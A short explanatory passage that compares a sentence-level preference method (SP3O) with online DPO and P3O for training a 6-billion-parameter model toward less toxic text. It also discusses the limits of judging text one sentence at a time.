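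Comparing smaller pieces of text is another way to get finer credit, and it needs no reward model. Assmus and colleagues tested this by training a 6-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text. They used an existing toxicity scorer as the judge, so the true reward was known. SP3O compared single sentences, while online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations. With continuations of 64 tokens, SP3O reached lower toxicity than online DPO at the same distance from the starting model, and did about as well as P3O. With 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than it did with 64, while the other two methods reduced it more slowly.

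The judge read about the same amount of text for every method, but longer continuations contain more sentences, so SP3O received more labels. Its advantage may come from those extra labels as well as from finer credit. Toxicity is also easy to judge one sentence at a time. In a proof or a program, a sentence can look fine and still cause a failure much later, so a judge who sees only that sentence would have no reason to mark it down.
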